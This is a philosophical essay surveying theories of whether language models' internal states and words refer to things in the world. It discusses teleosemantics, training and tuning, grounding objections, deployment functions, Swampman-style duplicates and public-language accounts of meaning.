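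The toy case cannot establish whether tuning works like this in real models, which is an empirical question. Tuning could also improve accuracy by teaching a model to avoid topics it often gets wrong, which would not require it to track anything about those topics. Quigley and Maynard's standard, which requires separate evidence of why a mechanism persisted, applies here too. Researchers could tune two copies of a model on the same questions, using judges who favour accuracy for the first and judges who favour good style for the second, and then look for states that survive or grow stronger only in the first copy.

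The model does not have to be especially accurate. After tuning with β = 0.5, it still outputs "Sydney" a fifth of the time. If the state behind that answer has the function of tracking capitals, the answer comes from a misrepresentation, just as a frog's snap at a pellet does on Millikan's view. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects on which the judges emphasised accuracy. They add that other common standards in preference tuning also concern the world. Helpful advice has to work when followed, and whether an answer is harmless depends on what would happen if someone acted on it. Instruction tuning alone might even be enough to give a model such functions, since following an instruction successfully often depends on facts outside the text.

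### Is tuning too small a change to matter?

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) accepts that feedback introduces standards concerning the world, but he finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a system has states that are about things. He says that such tuning is not why language models are so impressive, and that pre-trained models can do a great deal without it.

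Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that Grindrod confuses how impressive a system's outputs are with whether its states have content. The two have little to do with each other, since many simple animals have states with content, and a complicated machine could produce impressive results without any such states. Tuning could give new functions to states that pre-training built, just as selection for flight gave a new function to feathers that had probably already helped to keep animals warm.

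The objection may also be out of date. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what language models can do.

The size of the change could still affect how many states acquire new functions. On a selected-effect account, a state gets a function from tuning only if its effect on the judgements helps to explain why the state is still there. Light tuning that mostly changes a model's tone may explain the persistence of few states besides those that affect tone. Grindrod's observation is therefore a reason to expect brief tuning to produce fewer contents, but not to expect it to produce none.

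In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) raises a related worry. He imagines a language model that already handles dialogue so well that tuning leaves its weights unchanged. There are now two identical models, one tuned and one not. People upload and copy both until there are many identical files. The view he is attacking implies that only some of these files understand language, which he finds absurd.

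Søgaard argues against the claim that only chatbots trained on feedback can refer to things, which he draws from Butlin and from the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper. The revised paper allows some reference from pre-training alone, and neither version says that the models understand anything. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do accept that models with the same weights can differ in content, for example when one was tuned and the other reached the same weights by luck. A teleosemanticist can answer that many properties depend on history in this way, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, and so are its copies.

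Søgaard's case is harder to interpret because tuning changes nothing in it. If the judges consistently prefer some answers to others, DPO will normally change the weights, since it starts by treating the two answers in each pair as equally good. If training changes nothing because every answer the model gives earns the same reward, then the rewards have not favoured any state over another. The tuned model may then have gained no new function, in which case the two models do not differ in content. Søgaard anticipates this kind of reply and says it implies that two models could differ only at the hundredth decimal place of a single weight, yet one would have meaning and the other none. This would be a serious problem if functions had to be all or nothing, but selection in biology can also be weaker or stronger, and feathers did not acquire the function of flight in one exact generation.

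### Does reference require a body?

Harnad responded to the 2023 version in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), though he says he only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract. He distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to, as most people can with apples. Other words can be grounded indirectly, through definitions and descriptions. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But those 1,000 cannot get their meaning from definitions too, because the definitions would be circular.

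On this view, a learner needs some direct grounding of its own. Harnad says blind people can learn a lot about colour from what others tell them because they have connected enough other words to things they can touch, hear and do. A language model has no such words to start from, however much people tell it. Harnad allows that a language model that was also an independent robot might succeed if it could learn to recognise and handle things about as well as a person can.

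Coelho Mollo and Millière had already rejected sensorimotor grounding as an answer, and their reason applies to Harnad's original solution. In 1990, Harnad proposed connecting symbols to two kinds of inner representation. One kind preserves the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and the other picks out features that stay the same across a category. This connects the word "apple" to a sensory state but doesn't explain what makes that state about apples. A theory of content has to explain this for the apple-detecting state in a person's brain too. Teleosemantics explains it by a history of selection or learning, and does not require that history to involve hands or eyes.

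The reply works less well against the version in the blog post, which appeals to an ability to deal with apples rather than a representation of them. Harnad also asks what words mean *to* a system, while Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside whether models understand anything. To that extent both could be right, because a state might have content without meaning anything to the network it is in.

The comparison with human testimony is still disputed. Most people have never handled uranium, but they have handled metal, rocks and other things that help to explain what uranium is. A language model is connected to the world only through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière now call this complete dependence a substantial difference from the biological case. Given that concession, their argument works only if a state can get content from indirect information and a suitable function, even when the system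 has no more basic contents to build on.

### The octopus and its teachers

Bender and Koller's story of an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islanders is supposed to show that form alone cannot teach meaning. A bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it doesn't know what advice to give.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that form and meaning are not easily separated, since patterns in how people use words partly reflect how the world is organised. The messages therefore give the octopus information about the islands. They also point out that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. The octopus could lack such intentions and still have internal states that refer to things.

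Information is only half of what their account requires. The original octopus learns to produce messages like those it has overheard, and it succeeds whether or not they are true. Suppose instead that the islanders discover the octopus, ask it about the weather, and send down a fish whenever its forecast is right. It learns to use what the islanders tell each other about clouds and wind, although it has never seen either. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, the states that persist because they help with these forecasts could be about the weather.

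The new octopus might also be unable to help with the bear. Bender and Koller's story tests what the octopus can do in an emergency. A poor answer would show that it lacked knowledge or skill, but would not by itself show that it had no states about anything on the islands.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that the argument fails because the islanders in the revised story supply the standard of success. A frog that misses a fly goes hungry, but a false answer has no such consequence for a language model. Human judges compare the answer with what they know, and the model receives only their verdict. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes from the judges and is not its own.

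But teleosemanticists already accept cases in which one creature learns from another's verdict. A dog that searches luggage for drugs has no use for them and learned to find them because its handler rewarded it. Yet the state it enters when it detects drugs still seems to be about the drugs rather than the handler's opinion. The fruit sorter doesn't eat the fruit either, and the taster's verdicts were its only standard for sorting.

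The stronger part of Cojocariu's case is that the dog, unlike a language model, can smell what it is looking for. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon speak differently because "outside" now means a place without air, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Its states do not respond to the new surroundings until someone trains it on new text, which shows that the model is not detecting what is around it. But its states can still be about something, just as an old map still represents a city after the streets change. On a teleosemantic view, the advice could be wrong about Mars because the state behind it has the function of tracking where people can breathe.

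### Cameras and robots

Even if a model does not need a body, training it on images may not be enough. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argued in 2024 that this only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one, because the images are statistical codes too. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that images are not enough, but because of what the training rewards.

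Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is CLIP, a network that learns to match photographs with captions. In a training batch of 100 photographs and their captions, 100 pairings are correct and 9,900 are incorrect. Training moves the vectors of each correct pair closer together and those of the incorrect pairs further apart. This gives CLIP a limited kind of sensorimotor grounding, since it connects representations of words to representations of images. But CLIP is trained only to match the two. If everyone who uploaded a picture of a fox had labelled it "cat", CLIP would do well by pairing pictures of foxes with the word "cat". Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear pressure in training for CLIP to develop states about the things in the photographs, and they doubt that its states refer to anything in the world.

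That verdict is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello-GPT. A photograph of a dog and the caption "our dog on the beach" match because a dog was on the beach. Tracking dogs could therefore be an efficient way to match new photographs to new captions, much as tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves. If selection for a means is enough in Othello-GPT's case, we need to look more closely at CLIP's internals before we can rule it out.

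Other systems, such as Flamingo, add image input to an existing language model. Engineers freeze the language model's weights and train a connection to it from an image network. The language model keeps whatever contents it had, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the connection adds nothing to the language model's reference.

They say the same about SayCan, a 2022 system that joins a language model to a robot. The language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, the language model might propose finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it over. If the robot dropped the sponge, the language model's weights would not change. The model's states therefore cannot have persisted by helping the robot succeed, so the robot's body gives them no new functions. A language model that had already been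 through preference tuning would keep any contents it gained from that tuning.

The case is different when training connects the model's own states to action. RT-2 and OpenVLA are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers start with a model that already processes text and images and train it further on robot control. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this plausibly gives internal states functions tied to success in the physical world, because states that carry information about the objects improve the robot's performance. In a 2026 post, they add newer examples, Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. They write that at least some states in these systems persist because they help to make "the world come out a certain way".

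How well this describes a given robot depends on how it learned. RT-2 and OpenVLA learned largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. This training scores a movement by how closely it matches the recording, much as pre-training scores a word by whether it comes next in the text. The recordings carry information about what works, since a demonstration usually shows a cup reaching the shelf, but the cup's arrival does not itself affect the score. The dispute about whether prediction can select for states about the world therefore applies to movements as well as words. The case for functions concerning the world is stronger for a robot whose weights change according to whether the cup ends up on the shelf, because its success in training then depends on the cup itself rather than on a judge or a recording.

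### Which part of an agent has the content?

All of these cases assume we know which network we are talking about. Many current AI systems are agents, which combine one or more language models with stored notes, search tools and programs they can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the underlying language model, a part that makes plans, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time.

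Suppose an agent that manages someone's appointments writes "dentist moved to Thursday" in a file and reads the file the next morning. Training shaped the language model that wrote the note, but no training has selected the note itself, which is only a day old. The note could get its content from the function of the whole agent, as Butlin says of the record his triage chatbot keeps. The agent's job is to get its user to appointments on time, and it can do that only if the note is right about the dentist. Alternatively, the language model could have the function of producing accurate notes, and each note could inherit its content from that general function, as each new bee dance does from the function of dancing. The first option depends on what people built the agent to do, and the second on whether anyone trained the model for this kind of work.

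Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a theory of content for language models may have to be modular, so that different parts of a model can get their contents from different histories and functions. The theory should meet the usual demands, such as allowing for error, but it should also identify which states carry the content and help predict what happens when a researcher changes them.

They also raise the possibility that the contents of a trained network may not match human concepts at all. Although people wrote the text and judged the answers, the pressures that shape a language model are unlike those that shape a child. A state that persisted because it helped to satisfy the judges might track a feature of the world that no human language has a word for. The state could then represent that feature accurately or inaccurately, and a researcher who labelled it "truth" or "Canberra" would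 be describing it only roughly.

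## The view that present use or later correction fixes content

Butlin, Mallory, and Coelho Mollo and Millière all hold that training fixes what a language model represents, but they disagree about which contents it fixes. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Iwan Williams (2026) argues instead that what an AI system's states represent depends on what people use the system to do. Cameron Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that a state's content depends on how the system's own learning would correct it.

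### Functions that come from deployment

Philosophers disagree about what gives an artefact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists four candidates: its designers' intentions, its users' practices and goals, its causal role in a larger system, and its history of selection and use. Teleosemantic accounts of neural networks rely mainly on history, while Williams combines the other three.

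Williams presented the proposal in Utrecht in July 2026, at the annual meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Etiological functions come from a thing's causal history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meanings. Williams proposes deployment functions as an alternative to etiological ones. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If a company puts a chatbot online to answer factual questions, answering them is one of the chatbot's functions, even if training only taught it to predict text. Butlin would call this an expedient function and deny that it affects content. In his earlier paper on structural correspondence, Williams treated predicting text as the task of a model with only pre-training. On the newer account, naming capitals would become a function of such a model as soon as someone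 used it for that.

A component's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function. In a chatbot that answers medical questions, for example, a state might contribute by carrying information about the patient's rash. The state then has the function of carrying that information, and so represents the rash.

The philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that people's intentions cannot give functions to the parts of an opaque neural network. A clockmaker intends each wheel of a clock to do something, but the states of a neural network develop during training, and engineers usually have no beliefs about what a given state does. Hurshman argued that without such beliefs, they cannot intend it to do anything.

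Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Researchers have found that minerals in the concrete form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it do so. Williams concludes that forming the plates is the minerals' function. An intention about the whole can therefore give functions to parts that nobody understands.

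The concrete may also have been through a kind of selection, so the example does not separate intention from history. Roman builders presumably kept using the mixture because their harbours lasted, and if so, forming the plates is also a selected-effect function. The two accounts differ over the first batch. For Williams, the minerals in it already had their function, because its makers intended it to last and the minerals helped. On a selected-effect account, the minerals acquired that function only when builders repeated the recipe.

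### Malfunction, error and explanation

Williams requires a theory of function in AI systems to distinguish working from malfunctioning, allow for misrepresentation, and fit the purposes for which people attribute contents to these systems.

The role function, a weaker notion, does not meet the first requirement. A part's role function is whatever it contributes to something the whole system does, so a part that stops making its usual contribution has a different role. Deployment functions, by contrast, set a standard, because people want the system to do a particular thing. A component that should carry information about rashes but doesn't is malfunctioning, and it misrepresents the patient's skin.

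This works for an occasional failure, but less clearly for a component that never does its job. Suppose a copying error leaves one copy of a medical chatbot with a rash state that responds at random. The state contributes nothing to diagnosis in that copy, so by the definition it has no deployment function that it could fail to perform. Williams speaks of components that fail to make their "characteristic" contribution, but the obvious way to identify this component's characteristic contribution is to look at the original model, which means relying on the copy's past.

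Selected-effect functions also meet the first two requirements, so Williams's objection to them depends on the third. Researchers who study the insides of AI models usually want to predict failures, fix bad behaviour and build more useful systems. They therefore care about how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, which may differ from the tasks that training favoured.

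Yet researchers have a practical reason to care about both the present function and the older one, because they sometimes need the older one to explain a present failure. Suppose a publisher uses a pre-trained model to check facts, and the model approves a popular myth. On Williams's account, a state in the model has misrepresented the facts. An engineer fixing the problem will also want to know that training favoured states that track what people commonly write, because this helps predict which other myths the model will approve.

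### One model, two users

If use fixes content, a change of user could change what a state represents while every weight stays the same. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a similar case with a thermostat. The bent metal strip in the thermostat measures temperature because someone put it there for that purpose. If we used the thermostat for something else, the strip would seem to lose that function.

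Suppose a juice factory uses the fruit sorter, which learned from the taster's reports, to find ripe fruit. A shop uses an identical copy to find fruit that customers will buy. As before, the output unit fires for 305 of every 1,000 fruit, and the shop's customers would buy exactly those 305. On Williams's account, the unit in the factory represents ripeness and makes the same 65 errors, while the unit in the shop represents what customers will buy and makes none. On a selected-effect account, both units represent ripeness and make 65 errors.

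The two accounts agree on all the facts about the machines, including that the taster explains how the sorter got its weights and the customers explain why the shop keeps it. They differ over which of these facts determines when the unit is wrong.

Content would not always change with the user. The sorter's colour unit helps in both places by carrying information about redness, so it represents redness in both. Similarly, suppose one person wants a language model to answer a geography quiz, and another wants it to write plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice test. The model can help both by carrying the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so that it can give this answer to the first user and avoid it for the second. The state that carries this information has the same content for both users. A change of use is therefore more likely to affect the content of states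 close to a system's output than that of states that many tasks share.

One system can also serve two purposes at once. A wholesaler might send the sorter's record of each fruit to both the factory and the shop. When the unit fires for an unripe fruit that will sell, the firing is wrong about ripeness but right about sales. Williams's definition allows this, since a system can have several deployment functions, but then nobody can say what the unit represents without specifying the use.

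Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted to avoid making content depend on an interpreter, and this account does avoid it. The contents depend on people's purposes, but not on how anyone reads the states. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, for example, only intends to get an answer and does not interpret any of its activations. The account also avoids the circularity that Shea feared in an appeal to designers, because Williams is explaining only the contents of AI systems and can take human thoughts for granted.

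### Where a state's corrections lead

Buckner writes mainly about animals, and he starts from a difficulty for Dretske, who held that a state represents what learning recruited it to indicate. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning (P(F | N) = 1 for a state N and a condition F), the content is definite, but hardly any state qualifies because real learners make mistakes throughout their training. If a weaker correlation is enough, learners can make mistakes, but there are too many candidates for the content. A state that guides a bird's pecking may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and the bird's rewards correlate with all of them.

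Buckner's solution is to identify a state's content by where the learner's corrections are leading. Suppose a state N currently responds to a set of features F in an environment. As the system learns from its errors, it changes which features trigger N. The content of N is the property, which Buckner calls F+, that N will very probably indicate better if such changes occur.

His main example of the mechanism is Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus. The model is a network that predicts what will come next in a stream of sensory information, then adjusts its weights to reduce the error in its prediction. If similar situations lead to different outcomes, learning pushes their activation patterns apart. William James described something like this in learning to tell claret from Burgundy, which had tasted almost identical to him until he practised predicting the labels. Learning also pushes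 together patterns that predict the same outcomes, because the network's middle layer has fewer units than its input. Over time, the patterns tend to settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together, such as the features of a kind of animal.

An animal's duck state, for example, may respond to a plastic decoy. From past learning, the animal expects quacking and feathers. When they do not appear, it may give more weight to quacking and less to the features that decoys share with ducks. The animal does not need to know that its state is coming to respond more reliably to ducks. It only compares what it expected with what it perceives, so the theory does not require the future to affect the present. An individual correction can be mistaken, but a mistaken correction tends to cause more errors, which later learning can reduce.

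Suppose a new fruit machine has a sugar sensor, so it can test its own predictions, and suppose all ripe fruit is sweet and no unripe fruit is. At first, one of the machine's states fires for red fruit and leads it to expect sweetness. On the earlier figures, 105 of the 345 red fruit are unripe, so about 30% of its predictions fail. If the state comes to require at least two of redness, softness and fragrance, only 35 of 305 predictions fail, or about 11%. The corrections are making the state track redness less closely, so on Buckner's theory it was already wrong about the unripe red fruit at the start. But no correction could show whether the state is coming to track ripeness or sweetness, because all the ripe fruit and only the ripe fruit is sweet.

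Buckner also describes a trip to the zoo where his three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, but she would very probably learn to, so he says her state already meant "cat" and she made a mistake. A historical theory can reach the same verdict if she learned the word only from examples of cats. The example is a problem for theories that limit content to what a learner can already tell apart, but Shea's and Millikan's theories do not limit it this way.

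The theory also suggests experiments, which is a stronger point in its favour. Ravens hide food differently when another raven can see them. Sceptics say that they may respond only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. In 2016, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner tested ravens that had learned to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then steal it. Later, the ravens hid food themselves near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. Although they could see no other bird, they behaved as they did when a rival was watching. They had connected a new cue to their old expectations. This suggests that they represent seeing and not just direction of gaze, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

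### Correction in language models

Applied to language models, the theory reverses Coelho Mollo and Millière's ranking of the two main stages of training, pre-training and learning from human feedback. Buckner excludes supervised learning, in which an outside source tells the system whether it was right, because the source would already have to know what the state should represent. Learning from human feedback looks like this kind of learning. Pre-training is closer to what he has in mind, since the network's predictions are checked against the text that comes next. But a network that receives only text can detect only errors about text. This leaves the question, also raised by Othello-GPT, of whether correcting those errors would bring the network's states into closer contact with the world.

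A further problem is that companies usually fix a language model's weights before people use it. Buckner's definition covers what a state would come to indicate "if it is revised at all", so a state might have content of this kind even if no revision ever happens. Still, something has to make one course of revision much more likely than the rest. In an animal, its own way of learning in its environment does this. A frozen model's developers could train it further in many ways, so the content of its states would depend on the company's plans. For example, continued pre-training might make the state behind the model's answers about capitals track what people write more closely, while rewarding accuracy might make it track the capitals themselves.

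Shea raises a more general version of this worry for functions that depend on the future. An enormous range of outcomes would be useful in some circumstances, so there are too many candidate functions. He adds that later events cannot straightforwardly explain why a system does something now. Buckner's theory reduces the first problem for animals by counting only revisions that are very likely in the animal's actual environment. In response to the second, Buckner thinks the purpose of content is partly to predict what an agent will do next, including how it will respond to its mistakes.

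Buckner also says that if an agent could not improve even with strong evidence of its errors, we should not give its states contents that go beyond the best distinctions it can make. A frozen model seems to be such an agent. If it calls Sydney the capital of Australia one time in five today, it will do so just as often next year, even if many users complain. Its states would have only modest contents, like the states of a frog that never stops snapping at pellets.

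Some kinds of correction are possible even when a network's weights are fixed. An agent that writes software may expect a test to pass, see it fail and change its approach. It has then compared its own prediction with the result, as Buckner requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite evidence that some networks carry out a process like gradient descent while they read a prompt, but the improvement ends with the prompt. If the agent saves a note about what went wrong, the improvement can last longer, but then the agent as a whole has learned, rather than the network inside it.

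A related proposal, in *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, is that many artefacts have mechanisms that compensate for disturbances and so keep a state connected to the same thing. That thing then sets the standard for when the artefact has broken or been fooled. The proposal does not require lasting improvement, so an agent that regularly checks its note about a dentist's appointment against the clinic's calendar could have a state about the appointment even if its network never learns anything new.

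### Duplicates without a history

Philosophers test whether history matters by imagining two systems that are physically identical but have different pasts. In a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a man. The copy, called Swampman, walks and talks like the original but has no history of selection or learning. If content requires such a history, his thoughts are not about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

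Coelho Mollo and Millière construct two versions for language models. In the one they call Swamp LLM, developers give a model M₁ the usual pre-training, instruction tuning and preference tuning. Another model, M₂, receives random weights and no training, but by an extraordinary coincidence all its weights match those of M₁. (If the models were the size of GPT-3, with each weight stored in 16 bits and every value equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion.)

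They hold that M₂'s states do not refer to anything. When M₂ comes into existence, its states have no causal connection to things in the world, and they have no functions because nothing has selected them. There is therefore no basis for calling some of M₂'s outputs correct and others incorrect. If both models say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, only M₁ is mistaken. But even brief fine-tuning would begin to give M₂'s states functions.

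The other version, Lucky Pre-Training, is the case described earlier, in which a model goes through only pre-training and matches a fully tuned model by luck. Unlike the model in Swamp LLM, it has whatever contents pre-training can supply. It lacks only the contents that the tuned model gets from preference tuning.

Swamp LLM's lack of causal connections matters less than its lack of functions. As soon as someone types "It is raining here" during a storm, M₂'s activations carry information about the weather. If M₂ still has no states about the weather, this must be because its activations do not have the function of carrying that information.

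Shea argues that functions of this kind need a history. In his example, lightning creates a simple system, Catcher, that reliably catches moving objects. It also creates Misser, which reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. If success were whatever a system reliably does, Misser's misses would count as successes. If a random change then made Catcher behave like Misser, Catcher might be making errors or succeeding at something new, and Shea argues that nothing about its present workings settles which. If Catcher had first caught some objects and learned from doing so, the change would clearly be a fault.

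Shea therefore accepts that a swamp system has no content at first, but he thinks it would soon acquire some by interacting with its surroundings. Theories that rely on evolution alone imply instead that it would have none even after a long life. Shea limits his claim to simple, unconscious states and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the beginning.

Millikan and Papineau defend the role of history in other ways. Millikan argues that humans are a kind united by common descent, so what we know about humans would be true of Swampman only by accident. Shea objects that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would, so Millikan needs to explain why content depends on descent when falling does not. Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining another liquid that behaves like water does not refute that discovery, and similarly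 a theory of how actual minds work does not have to cover Swampman.

Deployment functions lead to a different conclusion about Swamp LLM. If someone found M₂ and put it online to answer questions, it would at once have the same deployment function as M₁ in the same job, and "Sydney" would be a mistake for both models. Shea's theory leaves room for something similar, since he also counts design as a source of functions, as when someone uses a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch for the heating. But until someone uses M₂, its states have no contents on Williams's account either.

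Buckner's theory does not require anyone to have a use for the duplicate. Swampman would correct his mistakes just as the original man would, so in the same surroundings their states would have the same contents from the first moment. M₁ and M₂ would also have the same contents as each other, but if their weights stay fixed, these might be only the modest contents of a system that cannot improve.

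### Explaining a duplicate as optimised

Teleosemantics itself may not require an actual history of optimisation. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski starts from the idea that a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, and distinguishes two readings. On the historical reading, some process such as evolution or training must have optimised the thing. On the structural reading, it is enough that we can explain the thing well by treating it as optimised, whatever its past.

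On the structural reading, Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can predict a great deal about him by assuming that they match the world. We can predict a grandmaster's moves in the same way, by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win. M₂'s states would have meaning too, since we could correctly predict many of its answers by assuming that these states track the world's capitals.

But the structural reading also gives meaning to things that seem to have none. In a large enough universe, drifting gas will somewhere form the shape "1+1=2" for an instant. The assumption that gas spells out true sums predicts gas very badly in general, but it predicts this patch perfectly at that instant. Demski accepts that, on the structural reading, the patch would mean that one plus one is two. The historical reading avoids this result, and he regards the choice between the two as open.

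Demski was replying to James Diacoumis, who had objected that a view without an actual history is no longer teleosemantics. Diacoumis suggests requiring a producer and a consumer, as Millikan does, but without requiring a history. Swampman's brain has both, while the gas has neither. Diacoumis concedes, however, that without a history it may be unclear which of several consumers fixes the content.

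The structural reading can answer Shea's puzzle about Misser in some cases. If Misser has eyes, muscles and reflexes that all suit catching, apart from a small error in its aim, the best explanation of its structure as a whole may be that it is a faulty catcher. A very simple system has too few features to support such a judgement, but a language model has so many that one wrong answer about Australia could count as an error because it does not fit with thousands of right ones.

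This does not help when two targets explain a system's structure equally well. The sorter that learned from the taster and the one that learned from the grocer can have identical weights, so any explanation of one's structure also applies to the other's. If their output units still represent different things, the difference must come from outside the machines, either from the people who judged the fruit during training or from the people who use the machines now.

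## The view that a model's words carry their public meaning

Shea, Butlin, Williams and Buckner all ask what a system's internal states represent. Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that with language models we should start with the words they produce. If a chatbot writes "Aristotle taught Alexander", the sentence may be about Aristotle even if no state inside the network is about him.

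Grindrod appeals to theories of linguistic meaning because people wonder whether language models mean anything due to the models' skill with language, and these theories explain what it takes to use a word. Someone who uses a word relies on a language that other people have already made meaningful, whereas no existing system of this kind gives a visual experience its content. Producing a meaningful word may therefore require less than having a state with content. This matters to Grindrod because he thinks that pre-training gives a model no functions concerning the world and that later feedback is too marginal to supply them.

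### Using a name without having met its bearer

On Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to whatever stands at the start of a chain of uses, in which each speaker picked up the name from an earlier one. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who learns the name "Peano" from a single sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel.

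A language model trained on the same sentence seems to be in Luke's position. Its input was only text, but the word "Peano" in that text had a history leading back to Peano, and such a history can fix what a word refers to even when its user doesn't know the history. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" for Peano. They find the obvious reasons for excluding it unconvincing, though they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

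Kripke also required each speaker to intend to keep the reference the same. Gareth Evans objected that a name can change its reference despite such intentions. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo applied it to the island by mistake. In later work, Evans proposed that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Some of the information may be false. Producers can recognise the thing and add information from their own dealings with it. Consumers only use information already in circulation. (Evans applies these terms to speakers, not to parts of a system.) Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we still use it to refer to him.

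Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They can answer questions about Aristotle, then rephrase and expand on their answers, so they have evidently stored the information associated with his name. Butlin might reply that a model has only registered which sentences about Aristotle are common. This objection is less damaging here than it was to claims about internal states, because what people commonly say about Aristotle is exactly what a consumer needs to pick up.

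On this account, a model depends on people who have dealt with things directly, so part of what sceptics say about language models still holds. A robot that learned to recognise its owner might become a producer of the owner's name.

Evans still required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which of several people called "Aristotle" the speaker is talking about. Grindrod drops this requirement, citing Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to.

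### Is a model's "dog" a copy of ours?

Grindrod's other application uses Millikan's theory of public language. Speakers keep saying "dog" partly because it gets hearers to think about dogs, and hearers keep responding this way because doing so is often useful to them. Millikan calls such an effect a stabilising function, since it encourages both sides to keep using the word as before. Each new use of "dog" is a copy in a lineage. It has the lineage's function whatever the speaker is thinking, and even when it doesn't have the usual effect, for example because nobody is listening.

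A whole sentence can have a function too. The function of "There is a dog in the garden" is to give the hearer a true belief. It does this through a regular mapping between sentences and situations, which gives the sentence its truth condition.

Suppose a language model outputs "dog". To belong to the lineage, this token must derive from earlier ones. It does, because if English speakers had always said "hund", the model would have learned to output "hund". But if ants crawling over sand trace the word "dog", they would have taken the same path whatever English speakers said.

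Grindrod also requires the word's stabilising function to help explain why the word appears on this occasion. Copying the form is not enough, since a parrot that copies "dog" might copy a doorbell just as readily. People wrote "dog" where they wanted readers to think about dogs. That explains where the word occurs in the training text, which explains why the model outputs it now.

Much the same explanation applies to very simple programs, which is a difficulty for this view. A bigram model chooses each word based only on the previous one, so it may write "dog" after "my" because the two often occur together. Grindrod says that a bigram model's analysis of text is too shallow to capture why people use the word, whereas a large model has picked up many of the factors involved. But people's reasons for mentioning their dogs also explain why "dog" often follows "my", so the two models seem to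 differ only in degree.

An example Grindrod uses against content in internal states is also a problem for his own proposal. He says that a model trained on a meaningless artificial language would also predict it well. Training would thus copy words whether or not they had a function, which makes the model look like the parrot.

A better comparison may be a medieval scribe who knew no Latin and would have copied nonsense just as carefully. He still wrote Latin words, because his monastery wanted books that readers could understand. Companies train models on English instead of nonsense for a similar reason. The function of "dog" therefore helps explain the model's output because it influenced the builders' choice of training text, even if the training procedure does not depend on that function.

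### Sharing the concept of a rash

A chatbot's word "rash" could refer to rashes even if the chatbot had no concept of a rash. Butlin argues that his triage chatbot could also share our concept of a rash through our word for it.

He relies on social externalism, the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on how other people use the word for it. Hilary Putnam pointed out that someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false by calling an elm a beech. Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is mistaken, but he could not be mistaken about arthritis unless he had the concept.

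Philosophers have proposed three ways in which a word can pass on its reference like this, and Butlin argues that each would work for a chatbot:

- Deference means being disposed to bring one's use of a word into line with that of experts. Suppose the chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a tattoo, and the user corrects it. If the chatbot then changes how it uses the word, it is deferring.
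- A speaker may treat a concept and a word as guaranteed to refer to the same thing. Someone who first hears of "prairie style" architecture gets a new concept whose reference comes directly from the phrase.
- Other people's words can help someone keep track of things. If you always tell me when you hear a curlew, my thoughts can follow the presence of curlews although I can't recognise their call. A chatbot can follow its users' headaches in the same way.

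Butlin does not think that a model's lack of perception prevents its words from carrying their public meaning. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from infancy, yet she understood English and wrote books in it. A chatbot's beliefs about headaches would be very different from those of someone who has had one, but people with very different beliefs about viruses can still talk to each other about viruses.

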